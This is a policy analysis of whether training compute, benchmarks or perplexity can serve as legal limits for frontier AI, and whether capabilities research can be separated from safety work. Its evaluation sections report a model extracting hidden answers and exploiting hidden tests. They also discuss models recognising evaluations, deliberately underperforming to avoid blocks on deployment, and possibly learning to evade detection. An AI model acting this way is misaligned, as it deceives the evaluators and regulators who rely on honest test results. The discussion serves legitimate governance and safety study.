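Training compute still seems to be a good way to tell more dangerous models from less dangerous ones when they date from about the same time and their compute differs a few hundredfold. It is a poor way to rank models whose compute is closer, and any fixed threshold goes out of date within a few years.

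### Two views from 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued for using compute as a first filter. A run's total compute is known before training starts and is hard to fake, and a cloud provider can confirm it without seeing the developer's code. A threshold also spares small firms, because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost at about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26.

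They argued that more compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is its error in predicting data, that lower loss tends to bring more ability, and that more ability tends to bring more risk. These are only tendencies, so they called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use it to decide which models to test, then base most safeguards on the results.

They also thought that cruder measures should trigger milder duties, but a compute ceiling attaches an outright ban to a crude measure. They allowed an exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few rich companies, which fits a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP much better than one of 10^24.

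In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Small models were overtaking large ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B easily beat Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. On a public leaderboard, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Hooker also argued that nobody could justify choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, because scaling laws can't predict when a particular ability will appear.

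The argument about prediction is the stronger of the two, because a model's parameter count doesn't determine its training compute. Qwen3-8B is small, but its developers trained it for so long that the MIRI draft treaty would have prohibited it. Small models may have outperformed larger ones partly because developers trained them for longer.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute. That is compatible with Hooker's examples, because a small new model can beat a large old one while the largest new model beats both.

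### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

GPT-5, released in 2025, is the clearest exception to the pattern that more training compute produces a better model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI probably used less training compute for it than for GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. A compute limit set between their two totals would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed GPT-5, the better model.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, provide a way to judge the size of the gap. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single ability score. GPT-4 gets 1.60, GPT-4.5 gets 2.09 and GPT-5 gets 2.65. They then related the score to training compute:

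ability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much ability extra compute adds, and b measures the quality of methods and data. Three generations of Meta's Llama models give an average k of 0.168. With GPT-4.5's methods, OpenAI would therefore have needed e^(0.56 ÷ 0.168), or about 28 times as much compute, to match GPT-5. The multiple is uncertain because k varies between the Llama generations. The highest k gives a multiple of 16, and the lowest gives just over 100.

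Heim and Koessler predicted that improvements after pretraining would not let a model "leapfrog" others pretrained with orders of magnitude more compute. They cited estimates that such improvements were equivalent to a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. GPT-5's lead is probably a little larger than that, but some of it must come from better data and pretraining. Epoch AI's finding also does not mean that GPT-5 used orders of magnitude less compute. Heim and Koessler's prediction therefore still holds, but only narrowly.

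The benchmarks may also overstate GPT-5's capability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably favours mathematics and reasoning, the strengths of the newer models. On their scale, even o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, scores slightly above GPT-4.5, though few people who used both would have called o1-mini more capable overall.

Larger gaps in compute are still informative. Fithian's estimate of the chips and time that OpenAI used to train GPT-6 Astra implies at least 4 to 6 × 10^26 FLOP, assuming chips as fast as H100s and 40% utilisation. That is about 500 times the MIRI ceiling. By the formula above, a 500-fold difference corresponds to roughly the whole step from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP in 2026 would be very unlikely to come close to Astra.

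A 25-fold gap gives much less protection. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* counts DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, among the near-frontier models of 2025. Its training took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, one twenty-fifth of California's reporting threshold.

### How fast a fixed limit wears out

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. It comes from better model designs, training methods and data. If the fall is steady, a fixed limit loosens like this:

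compute needed today for the same ability = limit × (annual efficiency gain)^years

Suppose the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as those that take about 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP today (10^24 × 3^5). If the compute needed falls by a factor of six each year, the same limit would allow models as capable as those that now take about 7.8 × 10^27 FLOP, well beyond the first test activity.

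Nobody knows which estimate of annual algorithmic progress is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, from a 2024 study. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold, one of them a guess by Amodei. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives 16- to 60-fold for models released between 2023 and 2025.

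| Annual fall in compute needed | Source of the figure | What a 10^24 limit admits after five years, in today's compute | Years until it admits what takes 10^27 today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | *International AI Safety Report 2026*, low end | 3.2 × 10^25 | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | Older estimates for pretraining | 2.4 × 10^26 | 6.3 |
| 6-fold | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 7.8 × 10^27 | 3.9 |
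| 16-fold | MIRI, low end | 1.0 × 10^30 | 2.5 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, high end | 7.8 × 10^32 | 1.7 |

The five-year figures in the bottom two rows are hard to take literally because they far exceed any run attempted so far. The last column is more useful. Even at the slowest rate, a ceiling of 10^24 would permit the equivalent of a 10^27 run after about a decade, and at the middle rates it would do so after four to six years.

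The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers pretraining between 2012 and 2023. MIRI's analysis includes post-training and fits a trend to the models that got the most ability from their training compute. Some of those newer models may have done well because developers tuned them to the benchmarks or because test questions had leaked into their training data. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, so comparing only training compute makes them look more efficient than they are.

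Ho and colleagues use the same formula as before to get their figure. Among the best models, b rises by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed score falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. But the value of k, 0.168, comes from only three families of models, and the full range of estimates runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions can change an estimate by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the gain, in which case restricting only work on algorithms would miss the main cause.

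*From AGI to ASI* (2026) calculates that "effective compute" grows about 11-fold a year. It assumes that compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold, though it also cites a sixfold estimate for algorithms. A ceiling on training compute would stop cheaper hardware and higher spending from enlarging any single run, but better algorithms would still increase the run's effective compute.

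### Would progress continue under a ceiling?

All of these rates come from years in which the largest training runs kept growing. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to think progress would be slower if the runs stopped growing. Earlier research had found that training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed the main innovations of that period from small models, one at a time and then together, and measured how much more compute the models needed. At small scale, they accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and less than a 100-fold gain after adding innovations from other studies.

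Most of the missing gain seems to come from innovations that help more as training runs get larger. The most important was the transformer, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. In the experiments, the transformer's advantage grew from about 8-fold to 29-fold as the performance required of both designs rose. A 22,000-fold gain over 11 years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain over the same period is only 1.5-fold a year. At the slower rate, it would take 17 years before a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today could be trained under a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

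That would greatly strengthen the case for a compute ceiling, but it probably doesn't apply in full. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would allow vastly larger training runs, leaving developers plenty of room to exploit methods that work best at scale. The experiments also studied pretraining, whereas much of the recent progress has come from later stages of training.

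MIRI's rates apply to catching up with an ability that some model already has. Followers can copy published methods and train on the leader's outputs. If a ceiling worked, nobody would have built the dangerous model, so followers would have nothing to copy. This is a good reason to start a pause before such a model exists, and to treat 16- to 60-fold as too high for a pause that starts then.

### Ability that training totals leave out

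In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute. Fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a language model or similar system. Two years later, OpenAI was planning reinforcement learning runs large enough for it to hold one back as a separate safety measure. A rule that still ignored reinforcement learning would miss a growing share of the compute and much of the improvement in models.

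Every model that set a new record on the Ho scale after October 2024 was a reasoning model, which developers train with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. The best score rose by about 0.35 a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. Reasoning models can't explain all of this acceleration, which began several months before the first ones came out.

Reasoning also moves some of the computation from training to inference. Suppose a model solves a hard programming problem in 5% of its attempts, and a test program can recognise a correct solution. With 50 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%, yet the model's training compute is unchanged. Letting the model think for longer, search documents or use other software can have a similar effect. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that current thresholds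 do not capture any of this.

Large gains from longer inference take a lot of compute, so a compute ceiling would still be partly effective. *The Closing Window* suggests that dangerous amounts of inference might be feasible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring. But the inspectors would have to look for large-scale inference as well as training.

Distillation trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Training a student with 10^10 parameters on 10^12 tokens takes 6 × 10^22 FLOP, well below every proposed prohibition. If the teacher has 10^12 parameters, generating those tokens takes another 2 × 10^24 FLOP, which the EU's counting rule would include. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the teacher, which could be hundreds of times larger. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimates because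 the final training run only partly explains their abilities.

Distillation is probably less of a problem than reinforcement learning for a compute ceiling meant to stop anyone from passing today's frontier, because a student model mostly acquires abilities that its teacher already has. Distillation matters more if a dangerous teacher model exists and governments want to limit who has its abilities.

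### Whose compute counts

Developers can spread a training run over several sites if the sites exchange results often enough. This does not reduce the number of operations, so it should not affect a limit on the whole run, but it can affect a rule that applies to a building, cluster or customer.

Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* gives the example of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. It would have required data centres to check the identity of any customer who used enough compute to train a covered model. That threshold applies to each customer's compute use. If two organisations supplied equal shares of the compute for a model, the model's total would be twice each customer's, and the difference would grow with more organisations.

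The same ambiguity arises when training is spread over time. Hooker points out that developers often release a model between stages, and someone else continues the training. Counting compute for each model, whoever does the training, handles both cases better than counting it for each company. The second developer would then need a reliable record of the first developer's compute, and lawmakers would have to decide who is responsible when the combined total exceeds the threshold.

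Hooker also asks what to count when a product combines several models, or when AI agents work together. Adding up the training compute of every component would put some ordinary software over a threshold. Counting only the largest component would ignore what the combination can do, but it seems better for a ceiling on training, provided that another rule covers the finished system.

### Keeping a compute limit useful

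The most direct remedy is to lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. If a new model needed 2 × 10^23 FLOP to reach a test score that had previously taken 6 × 10^23, the expert panel that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose could cut the limit by two-thirds. They would add a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise.

Lowering the ceiling works for a while. At a threefold annual gain, a ceiling that starts at 10^24 FLOP falls below the 10^23 FLOP used to train the protein model after just over two years. After five years, it reaches 4 × 10^21 FLOP, a training run that eight H100s could complete in 15 days. At a sixfold gain, a single H100 could reach the five-year limit in less than four days. Long before that, governments would be restricting a great deal of ordinary science and could no longer find most violations.

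Where a law only requires reports, the regulator faces pressure to raise the threshold instead. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 will exceed 10^26. A regulator with that many reports to read would want a higher threshold, even though the models below it would be getting more capable. Heim and Koessler accept that better algorithms can justify moving a threshold either way. They also argue that a limit need not fall as fast as efficiency rises if society becomes better at coping with AI.

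Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with scrutiny of the top 5–10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures. That is a sensible way to choose models to audit, but an odd way to decide which models to ban. Some would be banned even in a year when every model was harmless. And if each year's ban removed the most capable models, the next year's cut-off would be lower.

A pause could instead limit effective compute, which adjusts a training run's total compute for the efficiency of its methods. In principle, this would keep more efficient methods from eroding the limit. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against it because there is no agreed way to measure effective compute, and developers can't reliably know it before training. A ceiling would then lose the predictability that made compute attractive as a measure.

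Counting the compute used in every stage of training is an easier improvement. Heim and Koessler objected that regulators would have to recalculate the total each time someone fine-tuned a model, but exempting small modifications would make this manageable. They also objected that no scaling law related ability to the combined total. That problem remains, because an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add more ability than one spent on pretraining. A separate, lower limit for later training, as in the MIRI draft, is a crude way to handle this, but better than a single limit on the total.

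No method of counting training compute will capture the abilities a model gains from longer inference, so a ceiling also needs capability tests. Testers should let the model use tools and think for as long as a determined user would allow, since a quick test would miss those abilities too. Under a pause, they would test the models that the ceiling permits, and if one turned out to be dangerous, governments could restrict it and lower the limit. By then someone would already have built the model, so testing can't replace a margin of safety in the ceiling itself.

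Slowing the research that makes training more efficient would address the cause of the erosion. If this cut the annual efficiency gain from threefold to 1.5-fold, a 10^24 ceiling would last 17 years instead of six by the measure used above. Governments would first have to identify which research to slow.

### What would show that a ceiling had stopped working

The clearest sign that training compute no longer identifies the most dangerous models would be a model trained below the ceiling that passed a test for a dangerous ability, such as running a whole cyberattack without human help. One confirmed case would be enough, because the ceiling is meant to prevent such models. If the model passed only after very long inference, regulators might respond by monitoring inference on large clusters, but if it passed with little inference, they would have to lower the ceiling.

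Regulators shouldn't wait for that case. They could give permitted models the same tests every few months and calculate how quickly the compute needed for a fixed score was falling. Suppose they believed that danger begins at 10^26 FLOP with the methods in use when the ceiling takes effect. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would then last 4.2 years if the compute needed fell threefold each year, and 2.6 years if it fell sixfold. If regulators measured a sixfold rate, they would have reason to lower the ceiling well before the third year.

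They could also check whether compute still ranks models from the same year by capability. A reversal like that of GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows that compute ranks models only roughly. If models with a hundredth of the compute regularly matched the largest ones, compute would no longer be useful even as a first filter.

A sudden improvement would be harder to recognise. In simulations, Ho and colleagues' method detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in 38% of cases where the pace had not changed. An alarm should therefore prompt closer testing, not an automatic change in the law. A pause would weaken the statistics further, because developers would release fewer new models to compare.

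*The Closing Window* describes the point at which lowering the compute threshold would no longer help. If a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably be infeasible.

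## Can capability be measured well enough to be a legal limit?

A limit on what a model can do would not weaken over time as a compute ceiling does, because any method that made a model more capable would also bring it closer to the limit. The thresholds proposed by Amodei and OpenAI share this advantage. But a regulator would need results that two competent testers could reproduce, and a model's score can change greatly with the software around it, how long it is allowed to reason and the rules on cheating.

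Today's tests can often prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but proving that a model lacks one is much harder. A rule that lets development continue below a threshold depends on this harder proof.

### Dangerous-capability tests and combined indexes

Dangerous-capability tests come closest to measuring the harm itself. Testers might ask a model to break into a copy of a company's network and record whether it succeeds. Rodriguez points out that whether a model can find unknown security flaws in software used by billions of people is a yes-or-no question, and Astra could find them. Whether a model gives meaningful help with a biological weapon is less clear-cut, because testers have to decide how much help counts and what to compare it with.

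A combined index measures general ability instead. The AI Futures Project suggests the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the method that Ho and colleagues used to put models on a single scale. The method assigns each model an ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and chooses the values that best fit all the known results:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (ability − difficulty)))

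On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, GPT-4 (ability 1.60 on the Ho scale) would score about 23%, and GPT-5 (ability 2.65) would score about 88%. Because the fit uses every benchmark at once, it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark.

A combined score can hide a large change in a single skill. Astra did far better than its predecessor on a benchmark of unfamiliar games, yet both models scored 61 on a combined index from the firm Artificial Analysis. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Artificial Analysis released a new version of the index the next day, with harder tasks and more private tests. A law that named an index would therefore have to name the version too.

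The AI Futures Project would have the government use the index to adjust the minimum shares of compute that companies must devote to customers and safety. An error of a few points would then change the required shares rather than make a model illegal.

### Perplexity

OpenAI favours perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

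perplexity = e^(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N)

N is the number of tokens, and each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a model gave four successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 25%, 80% and 10%. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 0.22 and 2.30, with an average of 1.15, so the perplexity is e^1.15, or about 3.2. The model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens each time. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

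OpenAI publishes log-perplexity, the average before the last step of the perplexity calculation. The test text is a fixed snapshot of the company's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The perplexities below are calculated on the assumption that OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
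|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Models still to come | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Unknown |

Unlike training compute, perplexity reflects better algorithms and data as well as larger runs. Zvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that a METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considered it a much better basis for pacing than compute for this reason.

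One of several problems Pachocki lists is that perplexity reflects only pretraining. It does not fall when a model learns to reason at length before answering, even though this makes the model far more capable. Zvi reads OpenAI's graph as showing little change between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. A limit set a little beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would probably have allowed most of what OpenAI built until late 2025.

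Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because each company trains on different data and splits text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models give the same total probability to a file of 1,000 bytes, and the negative logarithm of that probability is 250. If one model splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.78. The two models predict the file equally well, but their scores differ by almost as much as those of GPT-3.5 and the model that impressed OpenAI's mathematicians.

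Microsoft has suggested bits per byte, which divides by the length of the file instead of the number of tokens. Both models would then score 0.36. Microsoft has also shown that models can be compared directly. Its MAI-2 Base model, which uses OpenAI's method of splitting text, scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test set, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. But Microsoft had special access to that test set. A regulator would need its own secret collection of text, and the choice of text would affect the scores, since a collection of code favours models trained on a lot of code.

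Even with a perfectly comparable score, a legislator would not know where to put the limit. Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which score. The lowest achievable score is also unknown, and he expects smaller gains to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. Google DeepMind researchers say a low score doesn't prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

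### Astra's two scores on one benchmark

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar games in which a model has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. The nonprofit ARC Prize first tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions they needed to complete each level. A model's score depends on how its number of actions compares with that median. The games show how much a result can depend on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test, although they don't test whether a model is dangerous.

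On the day Astra launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations.

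OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explained in July why harness settings matter so much. After every move, the official harness discarded the private reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model had to work out the game again. Once the history grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

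Astra's score also depends on how long it is allowed to think. In the Standard harness, it ranged from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum. In the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning switched off.

The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. TNW points out that Sol's 7.8% came from that harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%, not the 99.9% that many reports use. A danger threshold, however, should use a model's higher result, because a determined user would choose whichever set-up worked best.

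Nobody can be sure that testers have found the set-up in which a model performs best. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but later cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built. If a regulator had approved the model based on the first score, that approval would have become doubtful even though the model had not changed.

### The length of task that GPT-5.6 Sol can complete

METR's time-horizon test uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR records how often a model completes each task and estimates the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

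When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
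|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | None given |

Discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust.

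Each treatment can be defended. A stolen answer should not count if the test is meant to measure whether Sol can do long engineering tasks. But a regulator worried about cyberattacks would want to know that a model can extract hidden code, and scoring the extraction as a failure hides that ability. A law with a 40-hour limit would have to specify the treatment in advance, since Sol would be within the limit under one treatment and over it under the other two.

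METR still judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark results from OpenAI and the long-term trend, which suggested that Sol was not far beyond existing models. That was a reasonable expert judgement, but it relied partly on OpenAI's own data, and OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says it changed no conclusions after OpenAI's review, and warns that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

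### When models recognise a test

All these results depend on a model trying as hard in a test as it would elsewhere. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) examined whether models can tell evaluations from real use. They collected 413 records of evaluations and 333 of real use, then asked 12 models to classify each one by answering up to five questions. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation as more test-like than a random record of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

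The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score overall. These figures also depend on method. Questions that worked well for one model could perform near chance on another, and 11% of the variation in the ratings of real conversations came from which model had written them.

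The study measures only whether models can recognise a test when asked. There is separate evidence that models also consider whether they are being tested without being asked, and that they act on the answer. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report on that model's tests, in which the share of cases where the model mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which models' safety-related behaviour changed when researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness. In June, METR saw Sol reason about its evaluation environment, and Astra reportedly recognised tests about half the time.

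Suppose a law sets its limit at completing 50% of a set of dangerous tasks. A model that could complete 60% of them, but recognised half of those as tests and deliberately failed them, would score 30% and appear to be below the limit. Rodriguez reports that researchers have caught models deliberately doing badly when a good result would have prevented their deployment. Nobody has shown that this explains a frontier model's low score on an official test, but a regulator could not easily rule it out.

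This problem affects positive results much less. If a model breaks into a well-defended system, it has the ability whether or not it suspected a test. Perplexity is probably also harder for a model to distort, because testers calculate it from the base model's predictions and don't ask the model to complete a task.

Good behaviour can also become harder to interpret as models improve. METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry that the model had learned to avoid detection. METR says that testing before release could never settle that question without deep access to the company's systems.

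### Testing before a model is finished

Because testers need a model that is at least partly trained, a capability limit always risks acting too late. Its supporters have several replies.

Developers could test a model during training. This works well for perplexity, which they can measure on each saved version. A law could require a company to stop pretraining when log-perplexity reached, for example, 0.70. Dangerous-capability tests are less informative during pretraining, since a base model is poor at following instructions and may gain the relevant skills only in post-training. A company would have to give an early version some post-training and suitable tools, test it, and repeat this as the run continued.

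A company could instead forecast the result from smaller models. Scaling laws make this fairly practical for perplexity, but not for a specific skill. The closest thing to an official forecast came from METR and covered only incremental development. After evaluating GPT-5, METR concluded that further development of this kind on similar models was unlikely to create risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves outside human control. It later found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, an improvement in line with the trend. A regulator could use such forecasts to approve small steps in advance, but they would be a poor guide to a model like Astra, which ARC Prize calls a "step-function change".

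A safety margin would help with both measurement error and late discovery. Under METR's usual method, the upper end of Sol's interval is 3.5 times the central estimate. If time horizons double every four months, a limit lowered by that factor would take effect about seven months earlier. A limit that covered the whole gap between 11.3 and 270 hours would have to take effect at least 18 months earlier. Imposing a limit this early has real drawbacks, and the calculation depends on someone knowing which time horizon is dangerous.

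Keeping test questions private prevents developers from training a model on the answers, which is why the AI Futures Project wants some private benchmarks in any official index. But a model can still recognise an unfamiliar test from its style. Regulators could use a method like Li and colleagues' to find the tests that models recognise most easily and make them more realistic.

### What a law could rest on today

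| Legal use | Measurement | Present support |
|---|---|---|
| Requiring safeguards or a halt after a test reveals a dangerous ability | A success that a second tester can reproduce | Good, where success is easy to define |
| Choosing which models to audit | A combined index, or a benchmark with the same harness for every model | Good |
| Tracking one company's progress | Perplexity on the same text each time | Good for pretraining; misses later gains |
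| Ordering tests during a training run | Perplexity on a regulator's own text | Plausible, but needs a common test set |
| Approving further development | Several kinds of test, with outside access | Weak near a threshold; better for models far below it |
| Banning every model above a fixed score | An index or perplexity | Weak; no known score marks the start of danger |

A fixed score could still serve as a deliberately cautious guess, like the compute ceiling in the MIRI draft. Perplexity would work better than a benchmark because developers can track it during a training run. The law would need a separate rule for post-training.

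How flaws in the tests affect approvals depends largely on who has the burden of proof. They help the company if the government must prove that a model is dangerous, but could stop the company for years if it must prove that its model is below the threshold. OpenAI accepts that interpreting shared standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", so a law would also need a way to appeal.

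Any approval should expire, and it should name the model version, its tools, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and how cheating is treated. Nvidia's result with Opus 5 gives regulators good reason to require a new test whenever someone finds a better way to use an approved model, even if the developer has not retrained it.

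## Can capabilities research be separated from safety research and other science?

If a company may use only 15% of its chips for capabilities research, or may use its newest model only for safety work, someone has to decide which projects count as capabilities research and which count as safety work. Some projects are easy to classify. Designing a faster training chip isn't safety research, and predicting the shape of a protein isn't work on general-purpose AI. But much safety research makes models more useful as well as safer.

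No definition proposed so far cleanly separates capabilities research from safety research and other science. This matters more for a ban on research, where misclassifying a project could make a scientist a criminal, than for a cap on compute, where auditors can misclassify a few small projects without much harm.

### Why restrict research at all?

A ceiling on training runs leaves researchers free to find more efficient methods, which would make the ceiling ineffective within years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also argues for restricting research because progress sometimes comes in jumps. It cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given ability about sevenfold, as much as around two years of ordinary progress. With steady progress, governments would have warning that their limits were failing,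 but a jump might come without it.

The other reason is that an approach other than deep learning (the training of large neural networks, today's dominant method) might succeed with far less computing power, and counting chips would then be little help. The MIRI paper also points out that people learn from much less data than current models do, which suggests that far more efficient methods exist.

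They call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but think it is necessary here. Under the conditional pacing that the Institute for Progress favours, most research would remain unrestricted, but officials would still have to list the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks.

### What the MIRI draft restricts

Article VIII of the MIRI draft covers four kinds of research:

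- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- methods of spreading training over many sites that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to get around the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips and their components
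- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The two entries on chips set no minimum size for an improvement, so even a modest one counts. The entry on training methods depends on the words "significantly" and "dramatically", which the draft doesn't quantify.

Some restricted research would remain legal. A Research Controls division within the treaty's technical body would class each activity as controlled or prohibited. Controlled research could continue if the researchers' government monitored it and made it available for review. The ban on prohibited research would also cover funding, hosting, supervising, teaching and publishing it. MIRI's proposal lists all of these to cover projects split between countries, such as one where a company in one country employs someone in a second who operates chips in a third.

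Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities. It has no matching exemption for safety research. The separate article on training lets the technical body make exceptions for safety evaluations, but those are only one part of the field. The omission is strange because the proposal suggests lifting the restrictions only after alignment researchers have had several years of success. Most alignment research would probably be legal anyway, since it wouldn't "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, but researchers would have to rely on the division's interpretation.

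Training runs above 10^22 FLOP face a stricter test based on the AI Technique Whitelist, the technical body's list of approved methods. The draft defines the methods behind frontier models broadly, including network designs, training algorithms, and how developers select data and split text into tokens. If the whitelist covers all of these, a laboratory training a protein model with 10^23 FLOP would need approval for how it selected its data as well as for its network design. The laboratory could agree on small changes with the technical body in advance and report them as it made them.

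The whitelist replaces the hard question of whether a method makes AI more capable with the easier one of whether it is on the list. An unlisted method in a training run would also be evidence that someone had done restricted research. The drawback is that a new way to make models more honest would have to wait for approval, just like a new way to make them more intelligent.

Every member country would have a representative in the Research Controls division, which would answer researchers' questions about doubtful cases and could redraw the boundaries of restricted research. The United States and China could each veto its decisions. In an emergency, the director-general could change these boundaries for 30 days, as with compute thresholds, so a legal project could suddenly become illegal. The proposal compares the division to the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which decides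 day to day which nuclear information is secret.

### Drawing the line by effect or by openness

Whether a project counts toward the 15% cap that Larsen and Dean propose depends on what it does rather than its topic. Their general rule counts any work with "any positive capabilities effects", but their definitions of individual categories are looser. Research outside the capabilities category may have "minimal" side effects on capabilities, and inference for safety work only has to avoid "significant" ones. A study of why a model lies that also gives engineers a minor idea for improving training would count toward the cap under the general rule, but probably not under the two looser definitions.

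They reply that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use its other compute to greatly advance capabilities. That seems right for a cap, because misclassifying a study that uses 0.1% of a company's compute barely changes its total, and auditors can concentrate on the largest projects.

Classifying research by its effects could still penalise more cautious companies. A company that did a lot of safety research that also improved capabilities would use up more of its capabilities allowance than a company that did no safety research. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious labs.

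The AI Futures Project's August plan includes an openness test, which requires companies to publish their safety work. Auditors would check only that a company had published the work, so nearly anything it was willing to share with competitors could count as safety work.

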